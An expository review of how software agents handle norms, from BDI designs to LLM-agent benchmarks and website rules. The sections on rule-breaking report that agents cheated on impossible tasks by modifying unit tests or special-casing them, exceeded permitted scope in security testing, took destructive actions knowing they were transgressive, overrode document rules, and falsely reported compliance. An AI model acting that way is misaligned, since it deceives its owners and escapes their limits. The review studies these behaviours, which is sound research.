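In 2009, Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck extended a common programming language for BDI agents so that agents could change their own plan libraries. In their system, Normative AgentSpeak(L), an agent receives each norm as a perception and may ignore it. If it accepts a prohibition, it suppresses every plan that contains the forbidden action while the prohibition is in force. If it accepts an obligation, it adds a plan for fulfilling it.

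In the market, the agent loses its plan to query 240 times a minute and chooses between the other two. If its programmer had written only the fast plan, it would have no way left to buy the parts. By accepting the limit, the agent has in effect regimented itself, because, as Winikoff and colleagues point out, an agent built this way cannot decide to violate a norm.

The norms in this system are also coarse. They can forbid either one exact instance of a plan or all its instances, so the operator could prohibit making exactly 240 queries a minute, or prohibit querying altogether, but could not set a limit of 100 queries a minute.

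A later design, which Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues present in *Nu-BDI*, removes both restrictions. The operator could write its limit as:

⟨F query(*Rate*) ∘ {*Rate* > 100}, connected, disconnected⟩

F marks a prohibition, and the part in curly brackets restricts it to certain rates. The last two terms specify when the norm becomes active and when it expires. Once the agent believes it is connected, it makes an active copy of the norm. It then annotates each query step in its plans with the condition for complying with the norm, *Rate* ≤ 100. A plan that cannot satisfy its annotations would violate a norm, and the agent detects this before executing the plan.

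The number of checks is at most the number of plans, times the number of steps in the longest plan, times the number of active norms. An agent with 200 plans of up to ten steps and 30 active norms would make up to 60,000 checks, which is little work for a computer.

However, the published procedure appears to contain a mistake. It negates each part of a prohibition's restriction separately and requires all the negations to hold. Taken literally, it would turn a ban on rates from 100 to 200 into a requirement that the rate be both below 100 and above 200, so no query would be lawful. The agent should have to satisfy only one of the two conditions.

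Annotated plans stay in the library, and the agent ranks them by utility:

utility = value of the plan + (norms fulfilled × *fw*) − (norms violated × *vw*)

The weights *fw* and *vw* set how much fulfilling and violating a norm affect a plan's value. Suppose the fast search is worth 10, the ten-seller search 8 and the late search 2, and that *vw* is 5. No plan gains value from fulfilment, because the agent can count a prohibition as fulfilled only once it expires. The fast search violates the limit, so its value falls to 5 and the agent asks ten sellers instead. Without the ten-seller plan, the agent would violate the limit, since 5 is more than 2, but if *vw* were 9, the fast search would be worth 1 and the agent would deliver late. Among plans of equal value, it prefers the one that violates the fewest norms.

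This formula gives every norm the same weight, regardless of importance. The agent also stops checking a prohibition after recording a violation. Eight minutes of fast querying therefore counts no more against it than one minute, so it has no reason to slow down once it has exceeded the limit.

Carrying out a plan can also bring a norm into force. Meneguzzi and colleagues describe an agent that helps emergency services respond to a flood in area 1. It must isolate the area, evacuate the people to another area and send in a rescue team from a third. One norm prohibits evacuating people into an unsafe area, and another requires the team to come from nearby (areas 2 to 4). Area 2 looks suitable for the evacuees at first, but isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, so a plan that complied with the norms at the start violates the prohibition at its second step.

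The agent notices this by simulating each plan and updating the active norms after every simulated step. Of the six combinations of areas, only evacuating to area 3 and sending the team from area 4 complies with both norms. The simulation assumes that every action succeeds, so an agent that relied on it would be unprepared if the road to area 3 were blocked.

### Agents that are unsure about the norm

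All these designs treat the agent's beliefs as certain, but an agent may have conflicting reports of a norm, or be unsure whether the situation it covers has arisen. In the n-BDI design by Criado and colleagues, each belief, desire and norm has a degree between 0 and 1. The agent learns of norms from several informers, called experts, who also rate each norm's importance, or salience. An expert gives a rating of 0 to report that the norm has been abolished.

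Their example is a firefighter who must abandon a rescue when it becomes too risky. Three experts rate the norm at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent gives less weight to experts who disagree with the others, so it arrives at 0.64, whereas a plain average would be 0.58. The other steps are:

| What the agent works out | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How relevant the norm is now | 0.64 × 0.5 (certainty that the rescue is risky) × 1 (certainty of being a firefighter) | 0.32 |
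| How willing it is to comply | 0.5/1.5 − 0.25/1.25 | 0.13 |
| How strong the new desire to leave is | 0.32 × 0.13 | 0.04 |

The willingness figure compares the consequences of complying and violating. The firefighter has a 50% chance of surviving if he leaves and a 25% chance of saving another victim if he stays. He values both outcomes at 1, and neither leaving nor staying matters to him in itself. Each fraction is the average value of the consequences, weighted by how likely they are. The result is above the example's threshold of 0.05, so he forms a desire to leave and abandons the rescue.

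Criado and colleagues tested the design in simulated burning buildings. They compared it with a firefighter who ignored the norm and with one who left whenever more than 31% of the surrounding squares were on fire, the best fixed threshold they had found. They measured success as the product of the two survival rates.

| Firefighter | Victims saved, as % of the achievable number | Firefighter survives | Success |
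|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the norm | 99.96% | 22.49% | 22.48% |
| Fixed threshold | 80.95% | 79.16% | 63.14% |
| n-BDI, values both lives equally | 87.83% | 76.80% | 66.76% |
| n-BDI, values his own life more | 84.22% | 79.80% | 66.17% |
| n-BDI, values victims' lives more | 99.87% | 36.46% | 36.41% |

The best n-BDI version beat the fixed threshold by less than four percentage points. This may be because it used the distances to the door and to the victims to decide whether to leave, while the fixed rule depended only on the fire, rather than because of how it handled uncertainty. Under the published rules, the norm's importance and the certainty that it applies affect the strength of the desire to leave, but not whether willingness passes the threshold. The experiment mainly shows that weighing consequences can work better than a fixed cut-off.

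In the market, sellers and other buyers could serve as the experts. A purchasing agent that gets three conflicting reports of the limit could slow down for the time being and then look for the official page.

### Deadlines and priorities

The programming language N-2APL deals with time directly. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, have the organisation that issues norms send them to agents as events in one of two forms:

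- obligation(agent, what to achieve, deadline, sanction)
- prohibition(agent, what to avoid, sanction)

An obligation becomes a goal with a deadline, and its priority is the importance the agent gives to avoiding the sanction. The agent stores a prohibition separately and checks plans against it. Every plan has a stated duration, and the agent can finish it in time if

next start + total duration − time already spent ≤ deadline

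For the fast search this gives 11:50 + 10 − 2 minutes, or 11:58, which is before noon. Slowing down and finishing the search of all forty sellers would take until 12:10, which is not feasible. If these are its only plans, the agent compares the priority of the order with that of avoiding the fine. It carries on and accepts the fine if the order ranks higher, and gives up the order if avoiding the fine does. According to Winikoff and colleagues, N-2APL does not consider norms when choosing between plans for the same goal, so the programmer cannot rely on it to switch to the ten-seller search.

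Some plans also need the agent's undivided attention. Alechina and colleagues give the example of a researcher who can review a paper while eating a sandwich on a train, but cannot review two papers at once. Suppose the operator also obliges traders to file a stock report by noon, which takes five minutes. The agent can finish both the report and the search if they can run in parallel, but if both need its undivided attention, they will take thirteen minutes and it has only ten, so it must drop whichever has the lower priority.

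The priorities form a strict ranking, in which one important goal outweighs any number of less important ones. If following the order ranks above avoiding the fine, the agent will risk a hundred fines to catch the courier. Alechina and colleagues accept this because deliberation would otherwise be intractable, meaning that the computing time could become unmanageable. With a strict ranking, an agent can consider its goals one at a time, from the highest priority down. If lower goals could together outweigh a higher one, the agent might have to compare whole combinations of goals, and twenty goals can be combined in more than a million ways.

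*N-Jason* (Lee, Padget and colleagues, 2014) extends Jason, another BDI language, so that agents can recognise previously unknown norms at run time. The programmer attaches deadlines and priorities to events and plans, and the agent reschedules its intentions when a new norm becomes active. Winikoff and colleagues write that N-Jason, unlike N-2APL, lets agents consider norms when selecting a plan. An N-Jason agent could therefore prefer the ten-seller search because of the limit.

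### When two norms conflict

No schedule can satisfy both the limit and a promise to check 150 suppliers within a minute of a hospital's emergency call. To detect the conflict, the agent has to establish that the two norms concern the same action, are in force at the same time, and cover overlapping rates.

Lawyers resolve such conflicts by preferring the norm from the higher authority, the later norm or the more specific one. Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman turned the first two of these principles into algorithms in 2009, and Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest adding these algorithms to the BDI cycle. The algorithms can narrow one norm until it no longer overlaps with the other, for instance by changing the limit to "no more than 100, except during an emergency call". But this changes only the agent's own copy of the norm. Unless the operator accepts the exception, an agent that relies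 on it will still violate the limit and may be fined.

An agent can also get into a conflict through a series of actions that each comply with its norms. In *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015) write norms in temporal logic, which describes how events may follow one another. If the action their agent would have taken without the norms complies with them, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it takes any action that does comply. It considers only the next step, because looking further ahead takes more computing.

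Suppose one rule requires a buyer that has reserved goods to pay for them in the next step, and another forbids payment while the buyer's account is under review. A buyer under review can reserve goods without breaking either rule, but if the review continues, it will break one whatever it does next. A weak standard of compliance allows the agent to stop running just before the violation. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also define strong compliance, which requires the agent to keep complying however long it runs. They prove that this is possible exactly when no such conflict can arise. An operator would do better to test its rules for conflicts before publishing them than to rely on each trader's software to avoid the conflicts.

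### What someone has to supply beforehand

Each of these agents can take in a new norm only if the norm is written in the agent's own formal language. The operator's notice is in English, so somebody has to translate it into an expression such as prohibition(buyer, rate_over_100, fine_500), using the same terms as the agent's plans. N-2APL detects a violation by looking for the prohibited result among a plan's listed effects. If the operator called that result "overload" and the programmer called it "rate_over_100", the agent will find no violation. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that no two terms overlap in meaning, which excludes pairs such as "not smoking" and "refraining from smoking".

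The agent's builder must also have included a way to handle norms. Of the earlier approaches that Winikoff and colleagues compare, only those based on social commitments work with an unmodified BDI platform, and these usually don't cover sanctions. Their own method also works with existing platforms. An engineer turns each norm into a goal with up to three plans: one for complying, one for knowingly violating the norm and one for when it does not apply. The engineer then links this goal to the right point in the agent's other plans. For the train ticket, that point depends on whether passengers can buy tickets online or only at the station. The running agent can weigh complying against violating, but it cannot add a norm the engineer has not prepared.

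Prohibitions on a state of affairs are harder for this method to handle than prohibitions on an action. To avoid being on a train without a ticket, an agent must foresee which plans would lead to that state, and BDI platforms do not provide this look-ahead. Winikoff and colleagues suggest instead prohibiting the action that leads to the state, in this case boarding without a ticket. They say this often works, although the two prohibitions are not equivalent.

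Open-ended terms such as "degrading the service" are the hardest to encode, because a programmer who picks a number replaces the rule with a narrower one. In the fire experiment, the norm concerned "risky" rescues, and the program measured risk as the share of surrounding squares on fire. A real firefighter would also consider smoke and a weakening floor.

### Letting a language model read the notice

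Language models can read the operator's paragraph as written. Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024), in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, propose using these models to build agents that discover norms, reason about them and decide what to do. They argue that traditional agents work only in limited environments and often depend on brittle symbolic reasoning, whereas language models have a rich vocabulary for norms. The paper also describes the challenges of building such agents.

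One could also combine the two approaches. The language model would translate the notice into a formal prohibition, and a program like N-2APL would check plans against it and schedule them. The model could also judge whether a search "degrades the service" and pass its answer to the program as a belief. The owner could still inspect the priorities that decide between the courier and the fine.

The weak point of such a hybrid is the translation. If the model writes "100 a second" instead of "100 a minute", the scheduler will follow the wrong limit. If the notice says that extra queries "cost 500 euros", the model has to decide whether this is a fine, which would make the extra queries a violation, or a fee, which would not. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) reports, in a summary of earlier research, that ChatGPT invented some content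 and lost some of the norms' nuance when Haque and Singh used it to extract legal norms. An owner could reduce the risk by keeping the original wording beside the formal version and having the agent test the translation on a few easy cases, such as whether 99 and 101 queries in a minute are allowed.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested how well five models understand norms. They used thirty short stories about five familiar norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a line, being punctual and giving up a seat to an elderly person. Each norm had six stories, in which a character followed or violated it and others praised, advised, scolded or ignored that character. In the most complex of the six, someone also punished bystanders for failing to react to a violation. The models answered eight questions about each story, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had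 violated it. They then answered the same questions about comic strips of the stories.

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL did best on the written stories, with more than 96% of answers correct. All five models did worse on the comic strips and had difficulty with the more complex norms. GPT-4o had generated the stories, which may have helped it. Two of the researchers decided the correct answers, and outside evaluators, who each checked one of the five norms, almost always agreed with them. Newer models have since overtaken those in the test, so current models would probably score higher.

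The choice of norms limits the result more than the age of the models does. The rule against littering appears many times in any language model's training text, so the model can answer correctly without taking in anything new. The purchasing agent, however, has to learn an arbitrary number from a notice two minutes into a search, and learn the new number when the operator changes it the following week. A test of that ability would use invented rules, change them partway through a task and compare the agent's plans before and after.

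The models also judged other people's conduct in the stories, so their answers did not show what a model would do itself if following the norm meant missing the courier. In a hybrid, the symbolic program makes that decision using priorities set by the owner. If the language model both reads the notice and makes the decision, there is no such list of priorities, and the owner has to test the model to find out how it behaves.

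## What language-model agents do when told a rule

Researchers can test how a language model responds to a rule by comparing what it does on the same task with and without the rule. They published many such comparisons in 2025 and 2026.

### One scene, three prompts

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 550 simulated scenes set in homes and public places. In each scene, the agent has an everyday goal, such as reaching a trash bin across the road, which it can achieve by either following or violating a social norm. The agent sees the scene from its own viewpoint and replies with a list of actions. Its explanations don't count toward its score, so an agent that recommends the crosswalk and then walks through the traffic has violated the norm.

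GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every scene with three prompts, for a total of 1,650 attempts per prompt. The scene, goal and available actions stayed the same across prompts.

| Prompt for the road-crossing task | Followed the norm (all tasks) | Followed it and reached the goal (all tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| "Please go to the trash bin across the road." | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus "Please follow traffic rules." | 43.9% | 34.5% |
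| The same, plus "Remember to use the crosswalk when crossing the road." | 63.8% | 50.6% |

With the first prompt, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of attempts. They did so by violating the norm in 779 attempts, nearly half of the total.

The effect of stating the rule varied greatly between the eleven tasks. Without a cue, no model returned a borrowed mop or washed a used dish, but when the prompt included the rule, models returned the mop in 50.0% of attempts and washed the dish in 42.7%. The rate at which they avoided other people's bedrooms rose from 0.7% to 71.3%. But compliance with the crosswalk rule was almost the same without the rule in the prompt (37.3%) as with it (38.7%), and models waited in line slightly less often when told not to cut in than when asked to follow social order.

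Zhao and colleagues also had a classifier assign one cause to each failure:

| Cause of failure, as % of all attempts | No cue | Broad category | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not identify the norm | 47.3 | 32.8 | 12.5 |
| Sacrificed the norm to the goal, or the goal to the norm | 6.8 | 18.0 | 21.9 |
| Other, such as misreading the picture | 25.6 | 14.7 | 15.0 |
| All failures | 79.7 | 65.5 | 49.4 |

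The first row describes failures to recognize the norm, and naming the rule removes most of them. Failures in the second row become more common partly because an agent has to notice a norm before it can trade it off against anything. But trade-offs also become more common among attempts in which the agent didn't miss the norm, rising from 13% without a cue to 27% with the category and 25% with the rule.

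Some of these agents gave up the goal to follow the norm. In one task, the agent is lost and should ask for directions without interrupting a conversation. Naming the rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of attempts that also achieved the goal fell from 56.0% to 42.7%, presumably because some agents avoided interrupting by not asking anyone for directions.

### General norms and particular facts

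An agent may miss a norm because it doesn't know the norm or doesn't notice that it applies. To tell these causes apart, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro three further kinds of help. The first was five general norms retrieved from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 norms. The second was a short description of the relevant facts, such as that several people were standing in an ordered line near the pickup point. The third was a hint from a small model they had trained to look at the picture and suggest which norm applied.

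| What Gemini 3 Pro received | Followed the norm | Followed it and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five retrieved norms | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| The broad category | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| The small model's hint | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| The relevant facts | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The specific rule | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The facts helped almost as much as the rule, while the general norms hardly helped. An agent needs both a general norm and a relevant fact to derive a concrete obligation, and Gemini apparently already had the norm. These models seldom fail because they don't know a familiar norm. Even the older models that Chowdhury and colleagues tested could reason about keeping one's place in a line, yet without a cue the newer models in the simulator waited their turn in only 9.3% of attempts.

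The comparison probably overstates the effect of the facts. A person chose them, and picking one fact out of a whole scene hints that it matters. In the bedroom task, the description also included an instruction to consider whether the agent should go in. No one checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant, so the result may be due more to poor retrieval than to the norms being general.

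### Learning a rule that nobody states

Models have already learned the norms about queues and crosswalks. Two other studies used norms too arbitrary for any model to have learned beforehand, and a newcomer had to work them out.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, add a small model, Gemma-3 4B, to a group that discusses difficult exam questions. The group has a secret norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". If the newcomer's message follows the norm, the others share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer answer. Otherwise, the newcomer receives only the words "No response." This sanction is hard to learn from because it doesn't indicate what the newcomer did wrong.

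The newcomer rarely followed the norm when given only a record of its last ten discussions, even with a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet. It did considerably better when a separate module analyzed the others' messages and edited its draft to match, though success depended heavily on the type of norm and the model running the module.

The modules also often copied individual members' harmless habits along with the norm. In one case the norm required a single symbol, but the module's description of it added a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and gave some members habits that used up many of those words, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy pointless actions less when copying has a downside, but the modules went on copying, and both the newcomer's answers and its compliance got worse.

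*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made the sanctions easier to interpret. A newcomer moves around a grid that represents a place such as a café or shop, where a hidden norm might forbid one of the doors or require an L-shaped queue. Anyone who violates the norm gets a visible red cross for one step, and the newcomer also loses points for its own violations. After 200 steps of learning, the newcomer keeps its final belief about the norm and faces new tasks in the same place, in which taking the shortest path always violates the norm.

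| Newcomer | Completed the task with no violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, inferring the norm | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, inferring the norm | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, inferring the norm | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more than twice as often when it was told the norm. The difference was largest for queueing norms, where its success rate rose from 20.8% to 91.7%. The human figure overstates typical human performance, because it counts only the best of about four attempts at each norm.

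The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after somebody else's, and hardly at all after watching others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must not come within six squares of anyone from another group. It saw other agents come that close 173 times without getting a red cross, but kept the belief until it received a cross itself. Most people who played the game said they had relied on watching others, or on both that and their own experience. An operator that publicly fines one trader should therefore state the rule rather than expect the other traders' agents to work it out.

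The two studies got different results on copying. Li and colleagues retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had mastered, this time giving all the other agents an irrelevant habit as well. The model still scored 100% on six of the norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. The red crosses may explain the difference, because they mark the offending move, whereas silence could be a response to anything in the message. GPT-5.6 Sol is also far larger than Gemma-3 4B, and norms it had already mastered are an easy test.

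### When the rule stands in the way

In all these experiments, an agent could follow the norm and still reach its goal. The purchasing agent's case is harder if slowing down means missing the courier. Several groups have built tasks that an agent can complete only by violating a rule.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, did this with programming. Programmers check code with unit tests, which are short programs that compare its output with the expected result. The researchers altered the tests to contradict the written description of the task, so a model could pass only by violating the description, which counted as cheating. All four prompts they tried included an order, in capitals, not to modify the tests.

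With the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 cheated in more than 85% of the tasks. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, and not to shape its code to pass. With that prompt, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's fell to 33%. On larger problems from real software projects, a strict prompt reduced cheating much less. GPT-5 cheated in 54% of these with a strict prompt and 66% with a looser one, while Claude Opus 4.1 cheated in 50% and 55%, respectively.

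Every prompt included the order not to modify the tests, so that order cannot explain the drop from 92% to 1%. The strict prompt also forbade the other ways of cheating and gave the model something permissible to do instead. A further experiment on the larger problems suggests that having a permissible alternative helped. When models could end the task by submitting a request for human help, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The order itself was often ineffective. When the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on these problems, they mostly did so by modifying the tests. Making the test files read-only prevented this, but models could still write code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer.

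Newer models cheat less, though an added prohibition doesn't always help. *Reward Hacking*, a page of notes on Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, lists these rates of cheating on impossible tasks:

| Model and task | Neutral prompt | Prompt against cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, programming | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer's screen | 24.0% | 31.6% |
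| Claude Mythos Preview, using a computer's screen | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The increase for Opus 4.6 on screen tasks may be due to chance, but it is still a reason to test a prohibition on each kind of work before relying on it.

In security testing, a client hires a tester to attack some systems and forbids it to touch others. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models thirty tasks whose goal lay outside the permitted limits. The models completed between 12.2% and 81.1% of the tasks when no limits were stated, and between 4.4% and 32.2% when they were. The completion rate with limits understates violations, because an agent can break a limit and still fail the task. Based on a second model's reading of the full records, an estimated 13% to 66% of runs contained a violation. It made no significant difference whether the limits came in a casual message or in a formal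 document with numbered rules.

Claude Opus 4.8 completed more of the unrestricted tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its rate of respecting the limits was 35.6 percentage points higher, so more capable models were not necessarily worse at respecting them. Caldwell and colleagues regard all their violation rates as upper bounds for ordinary work, where an agent can often reach the same goal within the limits.

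### Commands, fines and deadlines

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested a case very similar to the purchasing agent. They set up twelve models as a company's procurement assistant and asked each for a supplier of printer toner. The assistant's instructions included a regulation about suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and had no certificate, while the cheapest certified one charged $5,200 and took five days longer. Each model answered every version of the request 25 times.

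The researchers varied two things. The regulation appeared either as a command ("now requires purchases over $1k to use ISO 14001 certified vendors") or as a neutral statement that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases. Some versions added a fine. The small one was $2,400, with an audit described as unlikely. Five of the twelve models show the range of results:

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral statement, no fine |
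|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |

Wording clearly matters, but the neutral sentence, as Okamoto and colleagues quote it, doesn't state that anything is compulsory. A model that picked the cheap supplier may not have interpreted it as an obligation. An operator that wants agents to keep to a limit should therefore write "must" and state the number.

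Mentioning the small fine reduced compliance in seven of the twelve models and left the other five at 100%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with the Haifa day-care centres. In both cases, the fine may have worked as a price or as a sign that the penalty was mild. Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100% compliance when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely, which fits either explanation. In Haifa the effect outlasted the fine, but this experiment can't show whether the same would happen with the models, because the assistant starts each conversation afresh.

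Pressure from colleagues had larger effects. With the neutral wording and a small fine, mentioning a deadline left every model at 9% compliance or below, though some were already low without it. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, was at 8%. Adding an order to obey all laws whatever the user asked brought only Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100%, while GPT-OSS-120B reached 45% and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at zero. By contrast, mentioning that another company had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92%. The models in the grid world learned little from other agents' sanctions, but there they had to work out what each sanction was for.

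*Concordat* (2026) also describes customer-service agents that had to get an explicit yes before changing anything. They always did so with cooperative customers, but under pressure Claude Haiku broke the rule in 29 of 128 runs and GPT-4.1 in 13 of 50. In one set of runs, 8 of Haiku's 13 violations still earned full marks on the task because the final records were correct, so an owner who checked only the outcome would have missed them.

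### The same rule from a user and from a document

The market's notice will usually reach the purchasing agent as a page it reads while working, not as an instruction from its owner. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, measured how much this difference matters. They created seven fictional organisations with staff lists, documents and chat histories, and gave agents 97 kinds of office task that nobody could finish without breaking a rule. For instance, a payment might need two signatures and have only one, when everyone who could add the second is away. In one version the user stated the rule, and in the other it appeared in a company document that the task referred to. In half of the runs, the researchers also told the agent to keep going until it had finished, and sent it back to work when it stopped early.

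| Rate of violation, average of twelve open models | User states the rule | Document states the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure to finish | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| Pressure to finish | 8.5% | 43.6% |

When agents were under pressure to finish, 98.3% of their violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. A second model examined a sample of these violations and found that the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning in 89% of them. The usual reason for overriding the rule was the user's goal. One agent noted that an emergency procedure was only for payments that a bank had returned, and then used it to release a payment that lacked a signature.

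Training models to give documents less authority than users may lead an agent to discount a genuine rule in a document, although the experiment doesn't test that explanation. Without pressure, six of the twelve models violated document rules in 50% to 66% of tasks, and the other six did so in at most 6.2%. Gemma 4 31B violated the rule in 1.5% of tasks when the user stated it and in 66.0% when a document did. GLM 5.3 violated document rules in 1.0% of tasks even under pressure.

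How the user treats the agent also affects how often it breaks rules. In a related experiment reported in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026), a prompt to persist raised the violation rate from 38.9% to 68.8% in open-weight models and from zero to 27.1% in a commercial one. When a user asked for the basis of each action, the rate in the open-weight models came back down to 41.7%. When the user simply trusted the agent, it was 65.3%, about the same as with no user.

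### Acceptance or instruction-following?

Wynn and colleagues kept their norms secret because they think stating a norm reduces the task to following an instruction. The market operator would care whether an agent stays under 100 queries only because someone it works for told it to, or because it has accepted the limit and believes it is in force. An agent that has accepted the limit would also stay under it after finding the notice by itself.

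The comparison of users and documents comes close to testing whether an agent accepts rules as rules. If it does, who reports a rule should matter little, provided the agent believes the report. Gemma 4 31B's results look much more like instruction-following. GLM 5.3's are consistent with acceptance but don't establish it, because the user's task pointed to the document, and the model could have treated the document as part of what the user wanted. A better test would let the agent come across a valid rule without being directed to it, and later repeal the rule to see whether the agent's conduct changed back.

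Instruction-following also doesn't explain the hardest cases, where instructions conflict. If a user asks for a payment to go out today and says that no payment may go out without two signatures, a general disposition to obey doesn't determine which instruction wins. Something in the model's training or prompt must give one of them more weight, and a theory of acceptance is meant to describe what does. Obedience is also not necessarily an inferior motive, since Castelfranchi's ideal subject follows a norm because the authority issued it. Many of these models seem to follow instructions from the people they work for in a similar way, but seem less disposed to obey authorities that they only read about.

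Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, approach the question from the group instead of the individual. They argue that looking for human-like attitudes in language models could miss norms that arise in other ways, so they define a norm by behaviour alone and propose three tests:

1. Does the agents' behaviour become more uniform?
2. Does the uniformity disappear when the agents can no longer reward or punish one another? (It may persist if the group enforced it earlier.)
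3. Do repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different behaviours?

They apply the tests to an experiment in which 24 language-model agents met in pairs and chose names, winning 100 points if their names matched and losing 50 if not. Each group settled on a shared name, and the name varied between groups, so it counts as a norm. A model is not following a norm when it abandons a correct answer after reading that several other participants gave a wrong one, because those participants are lines of text that cannot react.

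By this definition, most of the experiments above are not about norms, because they involve one agent and a written rule. The definition suits conventions that develop among agents, but it seems too narrow for norms that an authority issues. The market's limit takes effect when the operator posts it, before any trader has rewarded or punished another. A limit that every market of the same kind needed would also fail the third test.

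Anagnou and Salge's distinction between two kinds of stake is more useful here. A stake is anything an agent acts as if it cares about. Experimenters can set some stakes in the prompt, such as points in a game or a fine for uncertified toner. Others come from training and persist across tasks. Ten of the twelve procurement models always obeyed a command that carried no penalty. The prompt offered no payoff for obeying, so their reason probably came from training. Gemini 3 Flash apparently had the same reason, but a small fine was enough to outweigh it. An operator that knows only how an agent behaves under a fine cannot tell which kind of stake makes it comply.

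Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs of what it recognises. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. In such cases, telling the model about the norm again would probably achieve little, because it has already recognised the norm.

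A model's statements about its own rules are weaker evidence than its behaviour. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), GPT-4.1 stated that it would refuse all requests for help with burglary. It then advised a user who wanted to persuade a neighbour that part of the neighbour's yard belonged to the user. The audit counts this as a broken promise, although the model may not have regarded the request as burglary. The evidence from the office agents is less ambiguous. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied in 12 of 20 sampled runs where pressure to finish had led to a violation. Anagnou and Salge also warn that an agent may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, then continue as before. An operator should therefore check an agent's query log, rather than ask the agent, to judge whether it has accepted the limit.

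## Rules that websites publish for AI agents

The web is the largest setting in which people issue norms to agents they do not control. A website's owner controls its server but not the programs that request its pages. As Kampik and colleagues point out, nobody has central control over those programs. Website owners are therefore in the same position as the market operator. They usually publish their rules in a robots.txt file, their terms of service, or both.

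### Two documents that often disagree

Webmasters introduced robots.txt in 1994 for crawlers, which are programs that fetch pages in bulk, for example to build a search index. It is a plain text file at a fixed address on each site, so a crawler can find it without help. The market operator's file might contain these lines:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| User-agent: * | the next lines apply to every crawler that has no group of its own |
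| Disallow: /search | do not fetch any address on this site that starts with /search |
| Crawl-delay: 10 | wait ten seconds between requests |
| User-agent: GPTBot | the next line applies to OpenAI's crawler of that name |
| Disallow: / | do not fetch anything |

GPTBot should follow only the group with its own name. Other crawlers may fetch whatever the file does not disallow.

A robots.txt file can specify who must comply and which addresses they must avoid, but not a penalty or most conditions. A site's operator can allow fetching for price comparisons and prohibit it for training a model only by naming crawlers one at a time. The operator also cannot set a limit of 100 queries a minute. The closest option is a crawl delay, but *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that not every crawler supports it.

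Terms of service are a contract written in ordinary prose, so they can include purposes, limits and penalties. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) lists typical clauses, such as bans on bots, on sharing login details and on using content for machine learning. But terms have no standard address or wording, so a program has to find and interpret them.

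The two documents often differ. Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026), in *SCRAPEBENCH*, classified 1,895 of the most visited English-language websites by whether each document prohibits scraping, which means collecting a site's content automatically:

| | robots.txt prohibits scraping | robots.txt does not |
|---|---|---|
| Terms prohibit scraping | 501 | 1,024 |
| Terms do not | 101 | 269 |

A program that reads only robots.txt would therefore miss the prohibition on 1,024 of the 1,626 sites that have one, or 63%.

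### Why crawlers obeyed, and when they stop

Neither document prevents a request. Unless the owner adds some form of blocking, the server still sends its pages to a crawler that ignores the rules.

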